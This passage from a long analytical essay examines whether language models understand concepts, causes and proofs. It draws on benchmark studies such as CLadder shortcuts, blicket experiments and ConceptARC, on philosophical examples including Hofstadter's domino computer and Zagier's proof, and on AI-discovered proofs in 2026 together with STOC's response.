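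The researchers also did not give the same tasks to a human group, and some of the tasks were difficult. In one, the models had to create a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, and a specified number of outcomes in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Many people who understand that idea would need several attempts. The models also had to decide whether Reddit posts showed biases such as "naive cynicism". They were wrong about 31% to 41% of the time, but experts may disagree about such cases too. Most models failed less than 20% of the time when they had to write examples of these biases.

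In another experiment, which did not depend on the researchers' labels, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether what it had written was an example. They report incoherence scores from 0.02 to 0.64, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is what guessing would produce, although the lowest overall score in their table is 0.03. GPT-4o had the highest score, which means that it contradicted itself about a third of the time. It therefore seems to have had no stable interpretation of the concepts, rather than one mistaken interpretation of each.

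Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did much better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The argument about exams still applies to newer models if their mistakes differ from people's.

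### Repeating causes and inferring them

Causal questions raise a similar problem, because the answers to many of them are already in print. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, give the example of air getting colder at higher altitudes. Someone could discover this by measuring temperatures on many mountains and working out whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse, but a language model can simply learn it from an encyclopaedia.

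Correlations alone cannot settle causal questions, but Zečević and colleagues point out that text can contain the answers. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because wealth increases both. The figures for chocolate and prizes do not show this, but a written explanation can. A model trained to predict such text can learn which causal statements people make, and can repeat them without inferring any itself.

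Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only because the relevant facts were in the training text and training rewarded the models for reproducing them. To prove this, they would have to find those facts in the training text and show that they were the best answers for reducing training error. They consider this extremely difficult, if not infeasible.

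One of their own experiments counts against the conjecture. They gave models short causal chains, some of which used invented words such as "Quab" and "Wahrg", and asked whether the first thing caused the last. Of the six questions that used only invented words, GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 could not have learned what a quab causes from its training text, so it must have applied a pattern of inference to the statements in the question. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 learned this pattern from text too, which is probably true, but a system that applies a pattern of inference to new premises is doing more than repeating facts.

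People also learn most causal facts from others. Few have measured temperatures on a mountain, for example. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) observes that what models absorb from scientific text reflects real causes because the writers understood them. The boy whose house burned down also learned the cause from a reliable source, but he could not use that knowledge to work out what would have prevented the fire. A test of understanding should therefore require a model to use causal information that it cannot have just remembered.

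Researchers can ensure this by inventing a causal system and putting all its rules in the question. In an example from *Think Fast* (2026), a fictional substance called Dextranol becomes active when another, Rexvultane, is toxic, unless something else blocks the effect. The model must work backwards to find the one change that would produce a desired result. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used diagrams in which events trigger or prevent other events. In a small test, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 20 of 25 questions about the effects of interventions.

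### A causal test with shortcuts

Even questions about invented systems can contain clues to their answers. CLadder, a widely used test from 2023, uses a program to invent causal systems, write yes-or-no questions about them in English and calculate the answers. Several current models score above 90% on it.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a much simpler program could do nearly as well. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, on features such as question length, the presence of certain words and which of two probabilities was larger. It scored 87%. A program can answer many questions about whether a treatment helps by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

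The researchers also removed information needed to calculate the correct answers. When they deleted the description of the causal structure, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted one or more of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although nobody could have calculated the answers. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2 from almost always right to almost always wrong.

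Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from published copies of its questions. Their results for particular types of question fit this explanation less well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with both language models set to reason before answering.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 87 | 95 | 94 |
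| Average effect of a treatment | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Counterfactuals in systems without chance | 49 | 94 | 93 |
| Two independent causes of one effect | 100 | 95 | 70 |

The random forest did no better than guessing on the counterfactual questions, so the shortcuts it found cannot explain the language models' success there. The questions in the last row are about two independent causes. Neither affects the other, so the right answer depends only on whether the question says "affects" or "does not affect". A model that had learned this shortcut would score 100%, as the random forest did, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70%.

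Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81% to 95%. The training data was presumably the same in both cases, so exposure to CLadder alone cannot explain the difference. These models probably calculate many of the answers and guess when they cannot. They may also fill in missing information from general knowledge, as a person might assume that a medicine helps. That would explain some of their success on the incomplete questions, but not why deleting one incidental word would reverse an answer.

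Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate counterfactual test with abstract variable names. Every commercial model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did about as badly as GPT-3.5, a model several years older, which is strange given how much models have improved on other tasks. The scores may therefore reflect the one-word answers the prompt asked for, or problems with the test itself, rather than a complete failure to generalise. The random forest scored 79%, which suggests that surface features predict many of CounterBench's answers too.

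### Finding the rule by experiment

Researchers can also prevent a model from relying on memory by making it discover the causal system for itself. Psychologists have long used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it, to study children. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version in which the objects that affect the machine are called "nexioms". Each game had four objects and one of two rules. Under the OR rule, any nexiom turns the machine on, while under the AND rule all of them must be present. Players tested whatever combinations they liked, then identified the nexioms and the rule.

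The AND rule is harder to discover. If a single object turns on an OR machine, the player knows at once that the object is a nexiom. If two objects together turn on a machine, either one might be enough, or the machine might need both. Earlier researchers found that adults who only watch someone else's tests tend to favour OR rules. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found the same bias in language models. The table shows the number of games in which the player correctly identified both the nexioms and the rule.

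| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally did worse than the "top" people on the AND rule. No model could have beaten that group, because it included only people with perfect scores. GPT-5 did better than the adults as a whole, and in the AND games it solved, it needed about as many tests as successful adults (10.4 on average, compared with 11.2).

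GPT-5 may have practiced on blicket problems, because *REASONING GYM* (2025), a public collection of puzzles for training models, includes them. Practice could have taught it a good method, but the nexioms and the rule varied between games, so it had to find them by intervening on the machine. By Woodward's measure, a player who has found them understands this tiny system well, because they can predict what would happen with any combination of objects. The result also counts against the claim that language models only repeat causal facts they have read.

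There is less evidence about how far such abilities transfer. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) trained a small language model on nonsense causal systems and tested it on causal versions of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 36% on counterfactual questions, but only from 14% to 16% on questions about interventions. Real investigations also involve messy data that may not settle the question. Leban and Saarinen (2026) designed a test closer to these conditions, *CausalDS*. The model receives data from a newly invented causal system and a story about that system, and must analyse the data with software. The test also checks whether the model declines to answer when it should.

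### Keeping track of things in a story

A system needs to know what a situation is before it can work out what would change in it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested whether language models and people can follow the location of objects in short stories. In a typical story, Anna puts a postcard in a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. The question is where one of these objects is now.

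The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They were right 75.3% of the time on open questions, where they had to give the location themselves, and 79.3% of the time when they chose between two continuations of the story. Their accuracy on the open questions fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65% for the most complex.

For the models' version of the second task, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities a model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. A model with 410 million weights, tiny by current standards, did about as well as people. The smallest model in the same family, with 70 million weights, scored 53.5%, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 89.6%. Two models with about 70 billion weights were close to perfect at every level. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd choices, such as a volcano, changed the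 models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they were not just relying on where people usually keep keys.

The time limits were meant to capture ordinary reading, but they put people at a disadvantage because a language model can draw on every word of the story when it answers. The smallest models matched people only on the comparison of probabilities. Models without training in following instructions did no better than chance when they had to name the location.

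A simple heuristic could also explain much of the success. In the example stories for the open questions, a model can answer correctly by finding the last sentence that mentions the object and giving the last place named in it. This works just as well for made-up words. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify the method the models use. Asking what is now in the box would be a better test, because the answer depends on several sentences, and sometimes on something the story leaves unsaid. For example, if Anna removes the only key from a box, a reader knows that the box is empty.

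In earlier studies, models needed far more weights to keep track of the contents of numbered boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that those tasks were more like running a program than reading. They may be right, but those tasks were also harder to solve by looking up one sentence. The new result is good evidence that small models can extract an object's latest location from a story, but weaker evidence that they maintain a model of the whole scene.

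### The right answer by the wrong rule

Researchers can sometimes find out which rule a model followed if they ask it. In 2019 François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection with puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

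In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to three language models and asked for the rule as well as the new grid. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the grids right when it received the puzzles as text, and people who saw pictures got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the one the designers intended, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids.

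The intended rule in one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The numbers were arbitrary, so numbering the colours differently could have changed which objects the rule removed.

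The opposite happened when the models received pictures. With access to software tools, o3 produced 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. A score can therefore understate a model's grasp of abstract concepts as well as overstate it.

This comparison has weaknesses too. Beger and colleagues could not classify about a fifth of the rules people gave with correct answers, and nobody had collected rules for the puzzles people got wrong. People might also have noticed patterns in the numbers if they had seen the puzzles as text. A model may not have used its stated rule to solve the puzzle, although the rules matched the models' grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

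Giving a model more grids for the same puzzle is another way to test whether it has found a general rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the freely downloadable models they tried, solved 63% of the grids overall. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had either found the rule and applied it perfectly or failed every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. If its errors had been spread at random across the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1%. The 23% figure suggests a mixture of general rules, partial rules and slips. Even someone who knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in 20 would solve all ten grids in only 60% of the puzzles.

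Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's activations for different puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activations, even when the grids looked different. Activations were less similar for puzzles about the same spatial concept. The model therefore seems to represent some abstractions, though not mainly the ones the designers used to organise the puzzles. The researchers did not edit the activations, so they do not know whether the model uses this structure to find its answers.

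Newer models have made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, a harder test in the same series. It replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments whose rules the player must discover. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

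These scores are strong evidence that current models can work out unfamiliar rules by trying things. They do not show whether the models represent those rules in terms of objects and goals or incidental features of the display. Researchers could apply Beger and colleagues' approach here by asking a model partway through a game what rule it has inferred, then changing something irrelevant to the intended rule, such as the colours, to see whether the model still plays as well.

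## Understanding explanations, proofs and theories

A player who has worked out the rule of a game can predict what will happen next, but people expect more of someone who claims to understand a proof or a scientific theory. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use three examples from philosophy to argue that a world model, which they take to include the rules by which states change, is not enough for human-level understanding. They allow that an AI system might understand by other means, and object only to inferring understanding from the presence of a world model, as Ng did when he cited the Othello experiment.

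### A computer made of dominoes

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up shortly after they fall. Chains of these dominoes can split, join and run in loops, so a careful layout can carry out a program. Hofstadter's machine tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone stands 641 dominoes in a row at the input and topples the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that check whether 2, 3, 5 and so on divide 641 exactly. If one of them does, a chain called the divisor stretch falls, and if none does, the prime stretch falls instead.

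Suppose a bystander points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. "Because 641 is prime" is a much better answer than "because the domino before it never falls, and neither does the one before that." Gupta and Pruthi argue that a system that only tracked dominoes would miss the better answer, because tracking them would never reveal the concept of a prime number.

Woodward's what-if questions help show what the better answer adds. The table lists what someone with each kind of knowledge could predict about the domino in the divisor stretch.

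| Change | From tracking every domino | From knowing which numbers are prime |
|---|---|---|
| The input is 642 | It falls, after a long simulation | It falls, because 642 is even |
| The input is 643 | It stays up, after another long simulation | It stays up, because 643 is prime |
| Someone builds the same program from water pipes | No prediction | The matching pipe stays dry for 641 |
| The input is 642, but someone has glued down the start of the divisor stretch | It stays up | It falls, which is wrong |

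Tracking the dominoes answers several of these questions, so by Woodward's measure it provides some understanding. But it requires a new simulation for each number and does not apply to a machine made of anything else. Knowing about primes does not help find a glued domino, so understanding the machine well requires both kinds of knowledge.

The example is a good objection to equating understanding with physical simulation. It is less of a problem for dependency accounts, because they do not require every dependency to be causal. Whether the domino falls depends on whether the input is prime, even though a number can't physically cause it to fall.

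### Checking a proof and seeing why it works

Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof just means checking that each step follows from the ones before. He thought most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Gupta and Pruthi apply this distinction to a world model whose states are the lines of a proof and whose transitions are the rules of logic. A system with this model could confirm every line without seeing why anyone would have written it. Proof assistants such as Lean already do this checking, and few people would say that these programs understand the proofs they accept.

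Gupta and Pruthi illustrate the gap with a proof that Don Zagier published in 1990 as a single sentence. It shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 = 3² + 2². For such a prime p, Zagier considers all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p. He then defines a rule, f, that turns each triple into another:

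- if x < y − z, the new triple is (x + 2z, z, y − x − z)
- if y − z < x < 2y, it is (2y − x, y, x − y + z)
- if x > 2y, it is (x − 2y, x − y + z, y)

Applying f twice returns the original triple, so f sorts the triples into pairs, except any it leaves unchanged. When p is 13, there are three triples, and f swaps (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged. For every prime of this kind, f leaves exactly one triple unchanged, so the total number of triples is odd.

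The proof then swaps y and z, a much simpler operation. This also pairs up the triples it changes, and since the total is odd, at least one triple must stay unchanged. In that triple y equals z, so p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², which is a sum of two squares. For 13, the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 3² + 2².

A reader can check all of this and still not know where f came from. According to Gupta and Pruthi, many mathematicians find the proof easy to verify but hard to understand.

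One way to make progress is to ask what would happen if p were not prime. The number 21 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but it is not the sum of two squares. It has four triples, and f leaves two of them unchanged, (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1). The number of triples is even, so the argument breaks down. This happens because f leaves a triple unchanged only when x = y, in which case the number equals x(x + 4z). A prime can be written this way only with x = 1, but 21 is both 1 × 21 and 3 × 7.

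Someone who sees this knows what the conclusion depends on. A reader can check every line of the proof without knowing that. Someone who does know it may still not know how anyone thought of f, so understanding a proof also comes in degrees.

### Bohr's atom as the answer to a puzzle

Karl Popper held that people understand a theory only if they know what problem it was meant to solve and why earlier theories could not solve it. One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 theory that electrons can circle an atom's nucleus only in certain orbits. When an electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom gives off the lost energy as light.

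In hydrogen, the energy of the nth orbit is −13.6/n² electronvolts. An electron that drops from the third orbit to the second therefore releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts, as red light. A drop from the fourth to the second releases 2.55 electronvolts, as blue-green light. No drop produces a colour between these two.

Bohr restricted electrons to certain orbits to explain why hot hydrogen glows in a few sharp colours, known as spectral lines, although classical physics predicted a continuous spread. The restriction seems arbitrary to anyone who does not know about these lines. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that a system could simulate the electrons' jumps without understanding the theory.

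This is convincing as a claim about understanding Bohr's theory, but less so as a claim about understanding atoms. A student who could predict hydrogen's colours from its orbits would understand something about hydrogen, even if she had never heard why Bohr proposed them. Dellsén's phlogiston example relies on the same distinction between understanding a theory and understanding what the theory is about.

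Language models may have the opposite problem from the simulator. Textbooks usually introduce Bohr's orbits together with spectral lines, so a model can repeat the connection without being able to use it. A better test would be to ask which of Bohr's assumptions he would have had no reason to make if hydrogen had emitted light of every colour. Another would be to describe an invented theory and ask what observation could have prompted it.

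### Can an abstract fact be part of a world model?

Gupta and Pruthi consider the objection that they chose the wrong states, since a world model of the domino computer could include whether the input is prime, and a model of Bohr's theory could include the spectral lines. They answer that if states could include any mathematical fact, strategy or piece of history, the framework would be unfalsifiable, because its defenders could respond to any failure by adding another state. It would also be circular, because it would explain understanding by putting understanding into the states.

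The answer weakens the general thesis that all understanding consists of having a world model, because if anything can be a state, the thesis rules nothing out. Researchers can still check whether a particular network represents a particular abstract fact, and a claim that it does could be false.

Suppose researchers train a network to predict which of Hofstadter's dominoes will fall, and claim that the network represents whether the input is prime. To test this, they could choose a simple kind of probe in advance and try it on new numbers. They would need to compare its accuracy with that of simpler methods. Only 168 of the numbers from 2 to 1,000 are prime, so always answering "not prime" would be right 83% of the time, and a network that checked only for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 would be right about 90% of the time. A stricter test would exclude every number divisible by 2, 3 or 5, leaving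 165 primes and 100 other numbers, such as 91 (7 × 13).

If the probe passed this test, the researchers could edit the activations. They would input 641, push the activations towards "not prime" and see whether the network now predicted a signal in the divisor stretch. If the probe failed on numbers like 91, or the edit had no effect, they would have good reason to give up the claim or look for a different representation.

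Researchers have already found abstract structure of this kind, such as the rotations in the clock-arithmetic network, and Freeborn would count its reliable use as understanding. But a network might use primality to predict the dominoes and still be unable to give primality as the reason one of them stays up. To test this, researchers would also have to ask the network why that domino stays up, then change the domino machine and check whether the explanation changes correctly.

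### What someone who understands a proof can do

The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad explains mathematical understanding in terms of abilities. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) argues that a theory of understanding should describe these abilities without specifying what implements them, which could be a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians. Gupta and Pruthi use several abilities from his earlier work to argue that a world model would not be enough for understanding. The table applies these abilities to Zagier's proof and adds one from Avigad's recent chapter, the ability to discover a proof "and others like it".

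| Ability | What it would involve for Zagier's proof |
|---|---|
| Outline the proof | Saying that it counts the same triples in two ways |
| Pick out the key step | Seeing that everything turns on f leaving exactly one triple unchanged |
| Motivate the steps | Explaining why someone would choose these triples and this rule |
| Adapt the proof | Finding a similar proof about numbers of the form x² + 2y² |

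Avigad gives an example of how a proof can convey more than the truth of a theorem. If two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 × 13 = 65 = 4² + 7². High-school algebra proves this, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

but the right-hand side seems to come from nowhere. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a norm, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. This explains where the formula comes from. It also makes the proof easy to adapt. If we replace i with a square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same argument covers numbers of that form, such as 3 × 11 = 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

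Hamami and Morris's *Understanding in Mathematics* (2023) offers a more unified account, in which understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. Someone who has the plan should be able to outline the proof, pick out its key step and say what each part is for. On this account, Zagier's proof is hard to understand because its single sentence doesn't show the plan.

A language model's good explanation of Zagier's proof is weak evidence of any of these abilities, because mathematicians have been explaining the proof in print and online since 1990. A proof that an AI system has just discovered is a better test, since nobody has yet written an explanation for a model to repeat.

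### Discovering and adapting proofs

AI systems produced several proofs of this kind in 2026. *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) presents one found by a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI). Turturean chose the problem and built the system, which ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The copies looked for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised each other. AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper.

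The conjecture is about polynomials that take zeros and ones as inputs and give outputs between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the output when that input flips. If the polynomial is the average of 100 inputs, flipping one changes the output by only 0.01, so every influence is tiny. But the output also varies very little, with a variance of 1/400. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a low-degree polynomial whose output varies a lot must have at least one fairly influential variable. Turturean's paper proves that, for variance V and degree d, some variable has an influence of at least a constant times V^2.5/d⁶. It follows that an ordinary computer can approximate a quantum algorithm on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit, without reading vastly more of the input than the quantum algorithm does.

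Discovering a long proof is good evidence of more than the ability to check steps. As Avigad points out, a mathematician usually has an enormous number of possible next steps, and understanding guides their choice. With only ten plausible choices at each of 100 steps, a blind search would have 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. PSI's system must therefore have had some good way of choosing between ideas, although it could also make many failed attempts. This is evidence about the whole system, including its tests and supervising copies. It does not show that any single copy had the entire plan.

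PSI's system also adapted its proof to some extent. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the company then gave the system related problems, and that the system improved the result twice.

Another discovery came from applying ideas from one field to another. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart, and thought that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one using algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had considered a far-fetched approach to the problem.

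The mathematician Will Sawin explains that the obvious way to do this is to pick a richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it, but this only leads back to Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems. Unlike Strevens's physics student, the model recognised that familiar tools could be useful in an unfamiliar setting. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician who studied the proof, attributes the model's success partly to "superhuman levels of patience" and partly to its familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Patience might make up for some lack of insight, but the model still had to recognise which of its attempts were promising.

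### Outlining and motivating them

The evidence is more mixed on whether AI systems can explain what they have proved. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) isolates the place in the proof where the polynomial's degree matters. For each input, the proof assigns a weight to every variable so that changing any group of variables changes the output by no more than their total weight. Blanc, Docter and colleagues call such a set of weights a fractional certificate. When the degree is low, a small total weight is enough. The rest of the proof applies to any function with small enough certificates, whatever its degree.

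The paper separates these two parts, as someone who could pick out the key steps would. However, Turturean edited the paper and received comments from Blanc and colleagues, so it is not clear how much of its organisation came from the models.

Blanc and colleagues, who are experts in the field, worked to understand the proof and wrote a shorter version with some help from Anthropic's public models. They arranged it in four main steps and accepted a weaker bound, V⁸/d¹², to make the ideas clearer. They also answer questions like Poincaré's, such as why the proof does not use a simpler inequality. At one point, the proof turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no function by testing whether its output is above some threshold. Inputs whose output is very close to the threshold then need certificates with enormous weights. An inequality that depended on the largest certificate would therefore be useless,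 so the proof needs one that averages over inputs, in which these few bad cases hardly count.

According to Blanc and colleagues, all the key ideas in the shorter version come from the original proof, so the AI system had found ideas that people could understand and use. But Blanc and colleagues' explanation is evidence of their own understanding, and it doesn't show whether the system could have given the same reasons. Researchers could find out by asking a model with no access to such an explanation why the simpler inequality would fail.

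The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has been harder for people to follow. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method, so there is almost certainly no fast algorithm that does better. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with a Lean-checked version. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the 372 results OpenAI had released together.

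Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Here, a code is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading a small part of it. Moshkovitz complained that the paper relied on earlier results without discussing why they applied, even though researchers had proved that similar approaches could not work. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

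Moshkovitz complains that the paper does not motivate its steps. On Hills's account, understanding includes the ability to explain, so this would count against the system. It is weaker evidence that the system had no idea why the steps worked, because mathematicians who understand their own proofs sometimes explain them badly. If the construction really is unnatural, there may also be little motivation to give. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof exists.

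She also reports a success. When she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, for the main claims about the code's test, it put them together from statements scattered throughout the paper. This is a modest example of a model outlining a proof that was probably not in its training text. It is only one expert's account of one request, but other researchers could repeat the exercise with several new proofs and have experts grade the answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

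Gupta and Pruthi describe a system that can check a proof's steps but cannot recognize its overall strategy. Language models have often had the opposite strengths. Avigad wrote in April 2026 that they were good at suggesting promising strategies but less good at getting the details right, and that combining them with proof-checking programs such as Lean could make up for this. Lean checked both the Unique Games and the Aaronson–Ambainis proofs.

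### When people do not understand an AI's proof

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding its proof. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson accepted the proof of his own conjecture as correct but said he did not fully understand it. He was in a similar position to the boy whose house burned down, except that he could rely on a computer check as well as on other experts.

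His remark is about his own understanding and leaves open whether the system understood anything. Even if no person understood the proof, it follows that the AI did only if finding a proof requires understanding it, which is the point in dispute. Avigad can accept something close to that requirement, because he counts discovering proofs among the abilities that make up understanding. Searle would reject it, for the same reason that he denied understanding to the Chinese room. People's bafflement also doesn't show that the AI failed to understand the proof, since a proof that baffles people might be perfectly clear to whatever produced it.

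Organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, already have to deal with authors who do not understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI now makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems, the field or the reasons for studying them. For its 2027 conference, STOC therefore requires authors to submit a video explaining each paper. Authors may use AI in their research and writing if they disclose it.

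STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that covers the problem and its context, the key ideas and intuition behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. These requirements are close to Avigad's abilities to outline a proof, pick out its key steps and motivate them. An author must personally give the talk and appear on screen, although AI may help prepare the slides. Reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

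The committee's concern seems reasonable, but its rules don't show how many authors lack understanding. STOC received 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, but some of the additional papers could come from authors who understand their work and can now do it faster. Even if many authors turned out not to understand their papers, this would show only that they had relied on a system that could produce proofs without their understanding, not whether the system could explain those proofs.

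A video is also an imperfect test of the authors' understanding, because someone could memorise an explanation a model wrote. STOC worries about speakers who cannot answer basic questions, but viewers cannot question a recording. An examiner could learn more by changing an assumption of the theorem and asking which step would fail. In Zagier's proof, for example, a step fails when 21 replaces 13. The same question would work for an AI system if nobody had already published the answer.
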